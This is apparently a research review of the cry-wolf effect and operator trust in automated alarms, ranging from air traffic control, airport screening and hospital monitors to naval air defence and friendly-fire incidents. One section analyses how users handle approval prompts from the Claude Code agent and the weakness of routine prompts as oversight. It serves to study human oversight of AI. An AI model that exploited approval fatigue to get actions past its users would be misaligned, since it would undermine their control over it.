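Most of the experiments described so far tested students or online volunteers who used an unfamiliar aid for an hour or two, whereas a controller or nurse may work with the same alarm for 20 years. In *Understanding Is Key*, a field study of railway signallers, Balfe, Sharples and Wilson (2018) questioned whether laboratory findings on trust apply in real workplaces. They pointed out that laboratory participants know little about the work, that some kinds of trust may take longer to develop than an experiment lasts, and that laboratory rewards are only substitutes for real ones.

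### What changes at work

Training teaches operators to spot danger for themselves, so an alarm is often only one of their sources of information. An air traffic controller usually watches both aircraft on the radar display before a conflict alert appears, and can talk to the pilots. The students in Dixon's experiment had only a gauge that the researchers had made hard to read. Operators with good independent information can safely ignore a poor alarm, and even an accurate alarm may help them little.

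Accountability changes the consequences an operator faces for ignoring an alarm. After an accident, investigators will ask a controller about a true alert they ignored, but probably no one will ask about an unnecessary glance at the screen. This gives controllers a reason to check alerts. Airport screeners can instead face pressure to keep the queue moving, because people notice a long queue far more often than a missed knife.

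Over years of work, an operator may hear thousands of false alarms and start ignoring them, but also has time to learn what sets them off, which could help preserve trust. In Lees and Lee's simulator study, drivers who could see the cause of an unwanted alarm kept their trust in the system.

Balfe and colleagues watched experienced signallers at four British control centres, for 90 minutes each, as they supervised software that sets routes for trains. Signallers rarely switch this software off. When they disagree with it, they usually block it on one stretch of track or set a route before it can. An experiment that only let people turn the software on or off would miss most of these interventions.

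The signallers also filled in a trust questionnaire. Their understanding of the software was the strongest factor in their trust, whereas reliability usually comes first in laboratory studies. This may be because they all supervised the same dependable software, so reliability varied too little between them to explain much of the difference in their trust. Researchers often vary reliability widely in experiments.

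### Conflict alerts in air traffic control

A conflict alert appears on a controller's display when software projects that two aircraft will soon come closer than the rules allow. Some accident analyses had partly blamed the cry-wolf effect for collisions, so Wickens, Rice and colleagues looked for it among working controllers. In *False alerts in air traffic control conflict alerting system* (2009), they analysed radar tracks for 495 conflict alerts from US en route centres, which handle aircraft between airports. They checked whether each pair of aircraft was really on course to come too close, and whether and when either aircraft changed its path.

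Overall, 45% of these alerts were false, and the share ranged from 28% to 58% between centres. If false alerts teach controllers to ignore alerts or respond late, the centres with the most false alerts should have had the worst responses to true ones. Controllers at those centres did leave more alerts unanswered, but the researchers found no evidence that the unanswered alerts were true or that responses came later. Controllers had often changed an aircraft's path before the alert appeared.

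*Conflict Alerts and False Alerts in En-Route Air Traffic Control* (Wickens, Rice and colleagues, 2009), a companion paper with almost the same sample, covers 497 alerts from five facilities, 47% of them false. Again, facilities with more false alerts did not have more losses of separation.

The result is reassuring, but five facilities are too few to rule out a cry-wolf effect. With five data points, a correlation must reach about 0.88 to be statistically significant. If the roughly 270 true alerts were divided equally, each facility had about 54. With that many alerts each, a comparison of two facilities would detect a rise in ignored true alerts from 10% to 20% only about 30% of the time.

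Even at the best centre, 28% of alerts were false, so controllers everywhere may already have been slower than they would be with a nearly perfect system. Traffic also differs between centres. A centre with complicated traffic might have both more false alerts and more practised controllers, whose skill could hide the harm. Radar tracks show that an aircraft turned, but not whether the alert prompted the turn.

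### What controllers said on the radio

*Human Factors Analysis of Safety Alerts in Air Traffic Control* (Allendoerfer, Friedman-Berg and Pai, 2007) used voice recordings as well as computer records. The FAA requested the analysis after several incidents in which controllers seemed not to have responded properly to alerts. The researchers studied 607 conflict alerts and 178 warnings that an aircraft was too low, and listened for anything the controller said to deal with the situation.

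| Type of alert | Alerts | No response | Estimated share that told controllers nothing useful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conflict, en route | 231 | 62% | 87% |
| Conflict, near airports | 376 | 44% | 81% |
| Low altitude, en route | 46 | 91% | 97% |
| Low altitude, near airports | 132 | 61% | 87% |

The last column combines the alerts that received no response with those where the controller had already acted. Among en route conflict alerts, 62% received no response. In about two thirds of the rest, the controller had acted before the alert, which adds about 25 percentage points.

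These figures are compatible with Wickens and colleagues' finding that fewer than half of the alerts were false. If a controller has just told one of two converging aircraft to turn, the alert is true but of no use to the controller. Many of the unanswered alerts also involved flights that needed no response. Over half of the aircraft in en route conflict alerts had a special status, such as military flights in reserved airspace.

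The analysis by Allendoerfer and colleagues measures the burden of nuisance alerts better than their effect on controllers. If a controller overlooked a real conflict and the aircraft happened to turn away in time, the researchers would have counted the alert as a nuisance. They acknowledge that their data do not show how nuisance alerts affected performance, and they rely on research from other fields for the claim that such alerts make professionals less responsive.

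Their data on response times count against that claim. When controllers first acted after a conflict alert, the median delay before they instructed a pilot was 88 seconds. For low-altitude alerts it was 38 seconds, although an even larger share of those were unhelpful. Controllers apparently cared more about how urgent the situation was than about how often that type of alert had been unhelpful. But the comparison is based on only 23 conflict alerts and 9 low-altitude alerts.

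None of the 1,573 conflict alerts in the wider sample led to an operational error, the FAA's term for a controller letting aircraft get too close. The true rate could still be as high as one error in about 520 alerts, according to the 3 ÷ n rule for samples with no errors. At that rate, a network with 100,000 alerts a year would have nearly 200 errors.

Allendoerfer and colleagues also compare their figures with the 70% crossover from laboratory research. The comparison is misleading because the 70% figure includes the times an aid was correctly silent, while the FAA's figures cover only the alerts.

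The recordings also show that a rule can keep controllers passing on an alert they no longer trust. When a pilot asked why a normal landing approach kept setting off low-altitude alerts, the controller explained that somebody had entered the wrong safe altitudes for the area, and added, "we're required to give it".

### An alert that was almost always false

Conditions were far worse in the West African airspace that Diack, Blundell and Li, in *The Impacts of Systematic False Alarms on Air Traffic Controllers' Situation Awareness*, studied. The system there gave 315 short-term conflict alerts, the last automatic warning before a possible collision, between January and November 2023. Three experienced controllers reviewed them all and found two that were valid, which is a PPV of 0.6%. (The paper gives the false share as both 99.9% and 99.99%, but 313 of 315 is 99.4%.)

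In 229 cases only one aircraft was present. The system had failed to merge its radar position with the position the aircraft broadcast, so it treated them as two aircraft and warned of a collision. Another 29 alerts involved no aircraft.

Of 26 controllers who answered a survey, 19 said they analysed an alert before acknowledging it, and seven said they suppressed the alerts because there were so many. Nineteen reported extra workload, and ten reported a poorer grasp of the traffic. None of the 315 alerts involved an actual incident.

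The seven controllers who suppressed the alerts are the clearest sign of a cry-wolf effect in these air traffic studies, though this evidence is self-reported. The absence of incidents does not show that suppressing the alerts was safe, because only two alerts in 11 months were valid and the controllers had almost no chance to ignore one that mattered. They also had other warnings that were more accurate and came earlier, so the suppressed alerts were seldom their only protection.

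Managers can respond to false alarms too. IFATCA (2024), the international federation of controllers' associations, notes that nuisance alerts have led some air navigation providers to deactivate safety systems completely. A study of whether controllers ignore alerts would not detect this, because those controllers no longer receive the alerts.

### Explosives alarms at airport checkpoints

Airport screeners have less independent information than controllers. They see an X-ray image of a bag for a few seconds, and most never find out whether a bag they cleared was dangerous. *Science & Security* (2021), a newsletter from CASRA, a Swiss centre for security research, describes an experiment in which 122 professional screeners searched simulated cabin bags for guns, knives, complete bombs and bare explosives. Software drew a red frame around anything that might be explosive, and the screener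 decided whether to send the bag for further search.

The experiment compared three versions of the software. The last column of the table, which is not from CASRA, shows what the PPV would be if one bag in a hundred contained explosives. That is roughly the rate at checkpoints, counting the fake threats used for testing.

| Version | Hit rate | False alarm rate | PPV in the experiment | Alarms that screeners accepted | PPV at 1 bag in 100 |
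|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Typical of current equipment | 86% | 20% | 30% | 28% | 4% |
| Higher threshold | 60% | 5% | 50% | 48% | 11% |
| Current equipment, used on a quarter of bags | 21% | 5% | 30% | 32% | 4% |

Screeners accepted alarms about as often as the alarms were true. *Human-automation interaction in a simulated cabin baggage screening task*, a conference presentation, interprets this as probability matching, particularly for difficult targets. But the match is weak evidence for that, because a perfect screener who accepted every true alarm and rejected every false one would also accept 30% of alarms when 30% were true.

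Screeners' responses to true alarms are better evidence. With the software version typical of current equipment, screeners dismissed about half of the true alarms on bare explosives, so they found fewer of these explosives than the software alone had marked. Bare explosives have no wires or detonator and often look like a harmless lump of organic material. Screeners did better with complete bombs, which they can recognise without help.

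CASRA calls this a strong cry-wolf effect, but some of it may be screeners checking the alarm and mistaking an explosive for something harmless. A screener who took every alarm seriously would still clear the bag if the item inside the red frame appeared to be cheese. Screeners accepted true alarms more often than false ones, so they were not dismissing alarms at random. Whichever explanation is right, their checks were too unreliable to justify overruling the software, because a further search takes minutes and a bomb could destroy an aircraft.

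CASRA therefore recommends that screeners send every marked bag for a further search when the alarm's PPV is below 50%. This takes the decision away from the screener, and it works only if the airport can search that many bags. CASRA considers a 20% false alarm rate impractical but thinks checkpoints could handle 5% without more staff. Newer scanners based on computed tomography may achieve that rate while still catching most explosives.

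### When the alarm marks the wrong place

A screener can also pay too much attention to an alarm. In *Effects of false alarms and miscues of decision support systems*, Huegli, Chavaillaz and colleagues (2025) tested 112 screeners at an international airport and analysed the results of 99. Each screener inspected 534 bags. The software correctly marked 48 of 64 bombs and made 32 wrong marks, so 60% of its marks were correct (the PPV) for every screener.

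The groups differed in where the wrong marks appeared. One group saw them only on harmless bags. Another saw them only on bags with a gun or knife elsewhere in the image, and the researchers call these marks miscues. A third group saw an equal mix of the two.

The knife detection rate was about 8 percentage points lower among screeners whose software made miscues than among those whose software made only ordinary false alarms. All three groups detected between 90% and 93% of bombs, and their trust ratings did not differ. Some screeners probably missed knives because they checked the marked spot, found no explosive and stopped searching. This is nearly the opposite of the cry-wolf effect, and measuring PPV or trust would not have revealed it.

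The size of the effect is uncertain. The mixed group had half as many miscues as the miscue group but found no more knives. If miscues only drew attention away from knives, the drop in knives found should have been about half as large in the mixed group. Huegli and colleagues suggest that inconsistent errors are harder to adapt to, because people who saw only miscues could learn that a wrong mark meant another weapon was present. The result could also be due to chance.

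Both screening experiments tested professionals, but in simulations without a queue of passengers. The simulations also contained many more threats than real checkpoints do, so if low positive predictive value (PPV) does cause screeners to dismiss alarms, the experiments probably understate the problem.

### Missile warnings in an F-16 simulator

Fighter pilots have even less time to check an alarm. In *Effect Of False Alarm Rate On Pilot Use And Trust Of Automation*, Cafarelli and Hansman (1998) had US Air Force F-16 pilots fly combat and non-combat missions in a realistic simulator. A sensor with one of three false alarm rates warned of incoming missiles, and pilots could choose between two levels of automation or turn the system off.

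As false alarms became more frequent, pilots trusted the sensor less, preferred the lower level of automation and reacted more slowly to warnings, and more missiles hit their aircraft. The slowing was less marked at the higher false alarm rates, which suggests that most of the damage to reaction time may occur at lower rates. If controllers behave the same way, a comparison between centres with 28% and 58% false alerts could easily miss the effect.

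Pilots who said they had little trust in the sensor still preferred to keep it on in some form. Cafarelli and Hansman attributed this to the benefits and drawbacks of using it and to the difficulty and danger of the task. A questionnaire alone would have given the wrong impression of what these pilots would do.

This is the clearest cry-wolf effect among trained professionals, and it appeared even though slow responses had serious consequences in the simulation. The reason more missiles hit is less clear. The pilots' slower reactions could be the cause, but so could their choice of less automation, since the higher level improved survival.

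### Alarms on hospital wards

Hospital monitors give many more alarms than any of these systems. In the 2014 University of California, San Francisco study, researchers counted more than 2.5 million from 77 intensive-care beds in 31 days. Most were silent messages on a screen, but the audible ones came to 187 per bed per day. The researchers checked nearly 13,000 alarms for abnormal heart rhythms and judged 89% of them false.

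In a 2015 study, Christopher Bonafide and colleagues filmed nurses at work in a children's hospital to see whether alarms that required no action slowed their responses to later ones. Such alarms made up about 87% of the total in intensive care and 99% on an ordinary ward. The more of them there had been in the previous two hours, the longer nurses took to respond to the next alarm.

That looks like the laboratory effect, but it may partly reflect good judgement. A nurse who has checked a restless child five times knows that the sixth alarm is probably caused by another loose sensor. A larger video study by the same group in 2017 supports this. Nurses came sooner when the patient had already had an alarm that needed action, and much sooner when the alarm was for a potentially lethal heart rhythm. However, they slowed down as their shift went on, which suggests fatigue and is harder to explain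 as a judgement about each alarm.

Some patients die after an alarm fails to bring help. The Joint Commission, which accredits US hospitals, received reports of 98 alarm-related incidents between January 2009 and June 2012, and 80 of the patients died. Hospitals report such incidents voluntarily, so the true number was probably higher. But the reports also include alarms that staff could not hear or had set incorrectly, so they do not show how many patients died because staff had grown used to false alarms and ignored a true one.

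### Systems that act by themselves

When a system acts without waiting for the operator, a false alarm causes it to act unnecessarily. Operators cannot show distrust by responding slowly, so those who distrust the system mostly switch it off.

The US Air Force's automatic ground collision avoidance system, Auto-GCAS, takes control of an F-16 that is about to hit the ground and flies it clear. *Distrust of Automation* (2021), a set of Air Force slides published by the Australian Society of Air Safety Investigators (ASASI), reports that pilots fiercely resisted the system at first, even though it could save their lives. Engineers had been developing it since at least 1983, and the F-16 fleet began to receive it in 2013.

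Lyons, Ho and colleagues interviewed test pilots and found that trust depended on the system not intervening when there was no danger. Familiar recovery manoeuvres and good training also helped. Needless activations are a particular problem for fighter pilots, who often fly low on purpose and could not do their work if the system pulled up every time. The designers therefore had to make it act so late that a pilot still in control would already have pulled up.

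The system then saved aircraft, giving pilots visible evidence that it worked. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Fruits of Labor* describes a pilot who lost consciousness in a training flight and survived because the system rolled the aircraft upright. At the time, the system was credited with four rescues, including this one. In a 2017 field study by Ho and colleagues, the F-16 pilots interviewed generally trusted the system and mentioned lives saved as a reason. A dramatic rescue may raise trust as sharply as a dramatic failure lowers it, but it doesn't show how often the system acts needlessly.

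The Air Force had also surveyed pilots, explained how the system worked and improved its design in response, so it is unknown how much of the change in attitude came from the rescues. Balfe and colleagues point out that the test-pilot research did not cover how trust affected the way pilots used the system.

Drivers of cars with automatic emergency braking face a similar problem with less training and no say in the design. In February 2022, the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration opened an investigation into about 416,000 Teslas after 354 complaints of unexpected braking in nine months, or roughly one complaint for every 1,200 cars. This figure is a poor estimate of how often cars brake unnecessarily, because many drivers never complain and some who do may be wrong about what happened.

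The complaints show that false braking can cause harm that a false warning cannot. The driver behind may hit a car that brakes suddenly on a motorway, even if that car's own driver trusts the system. But a driver who no longer trusts the system but leaves it on is still protected in a real emergency, because the car brakes anyway. The cry-wolf effect is dangerous here only if it leads drivers to turn the braking off or override it, and complaint records do not show how many do.

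### Permission prompts from AI agents

Claude Code, an AI agent for writing software made by the AI company Anthropic, can run commands and change files on a user's computer. In manual mode, it asks for approval first. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of these prompts but reject 39% of the whole plans that the program presents for approval.

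Anthropic published the figures to explain why it was replacing most prompts with an automatic check, so it had an interest in showing that prompts work badly. The company had used the term "approval fatigue" in an earlier post, *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, to describe people no longer paying close attention to what they approve.

A prompt, like an alarm, interrupts the user to ask for a decision about a possible danger. The PPV of prompts would be the share that the user ought to refuse. The approval rate is not enough to determine this share. It would be 3% if users judged every prompt correctly, higher if they approved harmful actions out of habit, and lower if they refused harmless actions because they wanted something done differently.

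The sonar's alarm raises the chance of a mine from 1% to 15% because the sonar has compared the object with what mines look like. A prompt that appears before every command of a certain type involves no such comparison, so the user learns almost nothing from it about whether a particular command is dangerous. Its sensitivity, in signal detection terms, is close to zero, and the user has to read the command to find the danger.

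Reading every approval prompt may still be worthwhile. Suppose reading a prompt takes five seconds and always reveals a harmful command, which would otherwise take an hour to fix. Reading every prompt then saves time if more than one command in 720 is harmful. A 97% approval rate therefore doesn't prove that users approve too easily, and a careful user might approve even more if the agent's commands are rarely harmful.

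The high rejection rate for plans suggests that the same people do think about some requests. But a plan contains many choices that a user may disagree with, so a rejection doesn't necessarily mean the user saw a danger. Approval counts alone cannot show whether routine prompts produce a cry-wolf effect, but researchers could test this by randomly assigning some users to receive prompts only for commands that an automatic check rates as risky. If those users refused more of the same harmful commands than users who received every prompt, the harmless prompts would be the cause of the difference.

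### Where the cry-wolf effect appears

PPV alone does not explain which professionals stop responding to true alarms. Controllers in West Africa worked with a PPV below 1% and had no incidents, while screeners with a PPV of 30% dismissed half of the true alarms on the hardest targets. How well each group could recognise the danger without the alarm explains the difference better. Controllers could usually see a conflict coming, but screeners often could not recognise a bare explosive even when a red frame surrounded it.

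Another result from the 2009 study of conflict alerts fits this explanation. When the paths of two aircraft made a conflict hard to visualise, controllers relied on the alert system more but complied with its alerts less. They complied least when their own judgement was weakest and a good alert would have helped them most. Low rates of harm in air traffic control may therefore be due more to controllers' skill at finding conflicts than to any immunity to false alarms.

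The effect is most likely in real work when true alarms are rare, the operator cannot quickly confirm them and each response takes time from other tasks. F-16 pilots under missile attack, screeners looking at bare explosives and nurses with several patients all meet at least two of these conditions. Good independent information and knowing what sets off the false alarms both protect against the effect. A firm rule to answer every alarm can protect people who have neither, if the employer allows enough time and staff to follow it.

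This explanation comes from comparing different jobs, which also differ in pay, training and much else. Airports could test it more directly. They already project images of fake weapons into X-rays of real bags, so they know which bags should raise an alarm and whether the screener responded. As checkpoints replace older scanners with ones that give fewer false alarms, researchers could compare how often the same screeners dismiss true alarms before and after the change. The software would have to mark fake threats the same way it marks real ones. Some checkpoints would also have to change scanners later than others, so that researchers could separate the effect of a better alarm from that of a new training course or a busy summer.

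## Naval mine hunting, air defence and uncrewed vessels

Mine hunting combines the conditions in which operators are most likely to stop responding to alarms. Mines are rare, and an operator often can't tell one from a rock on the sonar picture. Checking with a diver or an underwater vehicle takes time. But one missed mine can sink a ship, so designers set the alarm threshold low. In peacetime a crew may go years without meeting a live mine, so nearly every alarm it has answered was false or came from a practice mine.

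Air-defence crews may also wait a long time for a real attack. When one seems to be coming, they can have less than a minute to respond, and acting on a false alarm can kill people.

Very little of the evidence on trust in naval systems comes from serving crews. Two mine-detection experiments tested a total of 120 students. One set of interviews produced nine accounts from naval intelligence work, and a recent survey of mariners and nautical students had 66 respondents. Accident inquiries examined serving crews, but only after the accident, when it was too late to measure how much a crew had trusted its equipment beforehand.

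### Students and sonar images

In *The Effect of Informing Participants of the Response Bias* (Knocton, Hunter and colleagues, 2021), 70 students at Dalhousie University in Canada looked for mines in sonar images of the seabed. Half of the images contained artificial mines, with enough noise added to blend them in. In two blocks of 100 images, an aid drew a rectangle around anything it classified as a mine. In two shorter blocks, the students worked alone.

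The aid used a different alarm threshold in each of the two blocks, but it classified 83% of the images correctly in both. The last row of the table shows what its PPV would be if only one image in a hundred contained a mine.

| | Higher threshold | Lower threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Mines that the aid marked | 39 of 50 | 45 of 50 |
| False alarms on images without a mine | 6 of 50 (12%) | 12 of 50 (24%) |
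| PPV in the experiment | 87% | 79% |
| NPV in the experiment | 80% | 88% |
| PPV at one mine in 100 images | 6% | 4% |

Before each block with the aid, one group of students heard how often to expect false alarms and whether the aid would find more or fewer mines. The other group did not learn that the setting had changed. Nobody received feedback during these blocks.

Students' trust ratings did not differ reliably between the two false alarm rates. The informed group trusted the aid more overall, although the difference was modest (p = 0.04).

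The groups also differed in how readily they reported a mine. When the aid gave more false alarms, uninformed students lowered their threshold from 1.12 to 1.01 on the c scale, where a lower number means reporting mines more readily. The aid's threshold changed by about 0.49, so theirs changed roughly a fifth as much. Informed students barely changed their threshold, which was 1.12 and then 1.09. Mines were equally common in both blocks, so an operator making the best use of the aid would also have barely changed their threshold. But the informed students were not reliably better at finding mines.

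More false alarms made the uninformed students more willing to report a mine, which is the opposite of a cry-wolf effect. They were beginners and received no feedback, so they probably mistook many of the false alarms for real mines. Knocton and colleagues point out that trained sonar operators would recognise more of the aid's errors. The equal trust ratings are therefore weak evidence that false alarms do not reduce trained operators' trust.

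The script's wording is another problem. It told students to expect a false alarm on 24% or 12% "of the trials", but those rates applied only to images without a mine, which were half of the total. A student who took the script literally would have expected twice as many false alarms as the aid gave. That may have made the aid seem better than promised, and could explain some of the informed group's higher trust.

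The aid also did not improve results. Students judged 70% of the images correctly in their first unaided block and 84% in their second, compared with 81% and 82% with the aid. Their sensitivity and self-confidence were reliably lower with the lower-threshold aid than in the second unaided block. Knocton and colleagues suggest that students who doubted themselves may have relied on the aid instead of studying the image.

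This experiment differs most from mine hunting at sea in the number of mines. If only one image in a hundred contained a mine, nearly all alarms would be false. The two settings would also no longer be equally accurate, because the aid would classify 88% of images correctly at the higher threshold and 76% at the lower one. Militaries do not release the settings of the systems they use, so outsiders can't calculate the PPV that crews face.

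A realistic experiment, with a mine in one image out of a hundred, would need 5,000 images to show each student 50 mines, or about 14 hours of work at ten seconds an image. A navy could avoid this by inserting artificial mines into the sonar images that its crews already review, much as airports project fake weapons into X-rays of real bags. It could then measure how often trained operators dismissed a true alarm or missed a mine that the aid had also missed.

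### When a colleague also gives advice

On a ship, an operator usually hears from other people as well as the machine. Reports from industry that operators widely neglected mine-detection aids prompted a 2023 experiment at the same university, which added a human adviser. Fifty students each judged 340 sonar images, saw advice from an automated aid and a "co-commander" in the next room, and then gave a final answer. The co-commander was really one of the researchers, and a computer supplied that person's advice.

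The aid was correct about 69% of the time and the co-commander 73%. Most of the aid's errors were false alarms for one group of students and misses for the other. Trust in the aid fell during the session in both groups, and the kind of error did not reliably affect it.

The aid's mix of false alarms and misses affected what students thought of the people involved. Those whose aid gave few false alarms and many misses trusted the co-commander more, and only they grew more confident in themselves. The researchers suggest that these students noticed that they and the co-commander were finding mines the aid had missed. The difference in trust in the co-commander was barely statistically significant (p = 0.049) and needs replicating. If the difference is real, questionnaires about the machine alone will miss some of the effects its errors have on a crew.

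Dorton and Harper, in *Trustable AI*, describe a case from service in which a machine's false alarm damaged trust between people. An aircraft carrier was training off Virginia when a junior sailor reported a dangerous aerial threat to the tactical action officer, who directs the ship's defence. The officer nearly called the crew to battle stations before realising that the threat could not be there. The sailor did not know that the software was designed to label each contact as the most dangerous thing it could not rule out.

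The officer stopped trusting the sailor, the sailor's supervisor and their whole section. The section spent nearly half of the deployment regaining that trust by making correct reports, and the sailor became afraid to make firm calls. Dorton and Harper worry that the officer might have hesitated over a real threat in the meantime. That would be a cry-wolf effect in which the officer doubted the people reporting the alarm more than the alarm itself.

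This account comes from interviews in which people with experience of intelligence work described events that had made them gain or lose trust in an AI tool. Nine of the accounts concerned naval intelligence, four about gaining trust and five about losing it. Errors or false alarms played a part in three of the five losses. Whether people could understand what the tool was doing played a part in all five losses and three of the four gains.

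One interviewee used a tool that was good at drawing attention to signals but poor at classifying them, and relied on it only for the first job. Lee and See recommend this kind of specific trust. But nine accounts can't show how common any of this is, and people recalling a defining event may remember a tidier explanation than they had at the time.

### USS Vincennes, 1988

On 3 July 1988, the US cruiser *Vincennes* shot down Iran Air Flight 655 over the Persian Gulf and killed all 290 people on board. The ship carried Aegis, a combat system that tracks aircraft by radar and helps the crew direct missiles at them. According to ADST's *USS Vincennes Shoots Down Iran Air Flight 655* (2014), the ship was pursuing Iranian gunboats at the time, and the airliner did not answer several radio challenges. The crew mistook it for an Iranian F-14 fighter preparing to attack.

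Rear Admiral William Fogarty led the Navy's inquiry. His findings contradicted what Admiral William Crowe, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, had first told the public, as the Los Angeles Times' *Initial Information on Iran Airbus Crash Found Critically Inaccurate* set out:

| | First official account | Inquiry |
|---|---|---|
| Speed | Over 500 mph | 400 to 475 mph |
| Height | 7,000 to 9,000 feet and diving | 10,000 feet and climbing |
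| Route | Outside the normal air corridor | Inside it |

The inquiry found that the crew had misinterpreted the Aegis data on the aircraft's height, speed and bearing, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Pentagon Clears Vincennes' Crew*. The crew also believed the aircraft was sending a military identification code, but the code was civilian. Fogarty thought that stress, fixation on the task and unconsciously distorting the data to fit an expected attack might have played a major role.

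On the *Vincennes*, Aegis showed the aircraft climbing, but the crew thought it was descending. Closer attention to the system's figures would have given them a reason not to fire. The inquiry therefore doesn't support citing the incident, as people sometimes do, as a case of too much trust in a computer.

The display may still have contributed. Defense Secretary Frank Carlucci announced changes to the screens that show critical information on approaching targets, and psychological testing for Aegis operators, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Iran Airbus Crash Tied to U.S. Errors*. He and Crowe said the mistakes were not due to negligence. In his memorandum at the front of the U.S. Department of Defense's *Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight 655* (1988), Carlucci asked that an administrative censure be withdrawn.

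### The Patriot shootings, 2003

The Patriot is a US Army missile system that detects aircraft and missiles, classifies them and can engage them largely automatically. On 22 March 2003, during the invasion of Iraq, a Patriot battery protecting an air base in Kuwait shot down a British Tornado jet that was returning to land, killing both crew members.

*Anatomy of a Fratricide* (Shukla, 2026) summarises the two national inquiries. The Patriot had classified the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar, and the Patriot's crew fired in what they believed was self-defence. The American board concluded that the jet's identification friend or foe (IFF) equipment was probably not working. This equipment answers a coded radio query to show that an aircraft is friendly. The Royal Air Force board also blamed the Patriot's criteria for classifying missiles, the rules for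 opening fire and the crew's training. The battery lacked communications equipment that would have given its crew more information about nearby aircraft.

Patriot missiles also brought down a US Navy F/A-18 over Iraq on 2 April and killed its pilot. In a 2005 report on the Patriot's performance in the war, a task force of the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, criticised the IFF equipment and the poor sharing of information between units. It also found that the Patriot operated largely automatically and that the Army had trained operators to trust the software, an approach suited to heavy missile attacks.

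That approach did not suit conditions in Iraq. The task force counted nine engagements of ballistic missiles and about 41,000 flights by friendly aircraft. If every flight had passed a Patriot battery and the system had mistaken only one in 1,000 for a missile, it would have raised about 41 false alarms in addition to the nine real ones.

In air defence, an official inquiry named trust in automation as one of several causes of friendly-fire losses. The Army had taught operators to trust the system, so their trust need not have come from long experience of it seldom failing. An American Patriot platoon leader quoted by Shukla said training battles were unrealistic because so much happened at once that crews learned only to react. Such training gives operators a false idea of the base rate of attacks, and may leave them expecting an attack whenever the system reports one.

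### USS Gettysburg, 2024

Early on 22 December 2024, local time, the cruiser USS *Gettysburg* fired at two F/A-18 jets returning to the aircraft carrier *Harry S. Truman* in the Red Sea. One missile destroyed the first jet after its two crew members ejected. The other passed just behind the second jet.

The *Gettysburg* was defending the carrier's strike group against missiles and drones from the Houthis, an armed group in Yemen. The ship's systems had tagged the two jets as "unknown" instead of "friendly", according to Air Force Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025). The crew believed all friendly aircraft had landed and took the jets for anti-ship cruise missiles, but the leading jet was slowing to land and had already checked in with the carrier.

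The ship's equipment had been unreliable for weeks. Shukla reports that its IFF failed an average of eleven times a day in the week before the shooting and five times in the last five hours, and that the ship did not report these failures to the strike group. Link 16, the data network that shares the positions of friendly aircraft, had also failed that evening. The Washington Times (2025) adds that a new watch took over while the jets were returning and did not know about the IFF fault.

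A broken IFF system can be worse than none if the crew thinks it is working. Suppose 90 of every 100 aircraft approaching a carrier are friendly, and that working IFF gets a reply from 99% of friendly aircraft and no hostile ones. An aircraft that doesn't reply then has only about an 8% chance of being friendly. If the equipment has failed and gets no replies from anyone, that chance is still 90%, but the screen would look the same.

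The Navy's investigation referred to an "expectation and false belief" that IFF and Link 16 were working. This was misplaced reliance, but it arose because other people had failed to pass on what they knew, not because the new watch had seen repeated failures and decided to trust the equipment anyway. Earlier watches may have grown used to resetting the equipment and stopped thinking of each failure as worth reporting, although this is a guess.

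U.S. Fleet Forces Command's *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (2025) gives three main causes:

- The *Gettysburg* had too few chances to train with the strike group.
- Its crew did not challenge the decision forcefully enough.
- The strike group lacked cohesion.

The cruiser had operated with the group on only seven of the previous 45 days, according to TWZ's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet*. The investigators concluded that the captain's decision to fire was wrong given all the information he had. They also found that he had a poor grasp of the situation and that his team could not help him regain it.

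Officials told TWZ that the Navy had also spent more than $55 million since the shooting to correct faults in Aegis, and that the IFF problem affected other ships as well as cruisers.

### False alarms that crews believed

In each of these shootings, the crew acted on a false identification, so the harm came from believing a false alarm, the reverse of the cry-wolf effect. A crew under attack can have good reason to act on an alarm that is probably false. If a missile would kill 100 people and shooting down a friendly jet would kill two, then under the rule from decision theory the crew should fire at anything with more than about a 2% chance of being a missile.

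That rule assumes the crew can only fire or hold fire. Because its cut-off is so low, it would allow them to shoot at many friendly aircraft, which makes a quick check very valuable. The Royal Air Force's inquiry and the *Gettysburg* investigation both identified information that could have corrected the mistake if it had reached the people deciding.

The strike group's rules made a late correction more likely. Shukla explains that it used "command by negation", in which a ship may act on its own unless a senior commander objects. The *Gettysburg* announced that it was engaging a target as it fired, and launched at the second jet about 40 seconds later. The strike group's watch officer did not order it to stop for almost five minutes. A crew that treats its commanders' silence as approval is like an operator who treats a silent alarm as a sign that all is well, because commanders and alarms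 can both miss things.

These cases can't show whether air-defence crews believe false alarms too often, because nobody has published a comparable count of the times crews doubted an identification, checked it and held fire. The Houthis had also tried to attack Navy forces more than 200 times since October 2023, so crews in the Red Sea faced real threats far more often than most crews do in peacetime.

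### Uncrewed vessels

The US Navy is also buying boats that steer themselves, which moves the operator off the vessel. A Reuters report published by TRT World describes two accidents during Navy tests in 2025. In July, a drone boat stalled off California. While officials tried to fix a software fault, a second drone boat hit its side, vaulted over the deck and landed back in the water. A few weeks earlier, a drone boat under tow had suddenly accelerated and capsized the boat towing it. The captain was rescued from the water and declined medical attention.

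One unnamed person with direct knowledge told Reuters that both accidents involved software failures and human error, including failed communication between the boats' systems and the separate software that steered them. The Navy and the two builders, Saronic and BlackSea, declined to comment. The Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit paused a contract worth nearly $20 million with L3Harris, which supplied some of the steering software.

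This account contains no evidence that anyone trusted the boats too much or too little. The captain of the towing boat may have had no alarm to respond to and no output to check before the drone moved.

Military Times reports that an uncrewed Corsair boat, built by Saronic, helped recover two Americans after an Army helicopter went down near the Strait of Hormuz in June 2026. In July, American forces used three Corsairs to strike a naval maintenance site at Bandar Abbas in Iran, their first use of sea drones in combat. A US official described uncrewed systems as effective, particularly in reducing risk to American personnel.

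Three Corsairs provide too little experience to calibrate anyone's trust. Even if all three worked perfectly, the 95% upper bound on their failure rate would be about 63%. Joshua Tallis of the Center for Naval Analyses, a research organisation, told Military Times that there was not yet enough evidence of a meaningful change in the use of such boats for strikes. In September, Iran said it had captured an American underwater drone that had malfunctioned during a survey.

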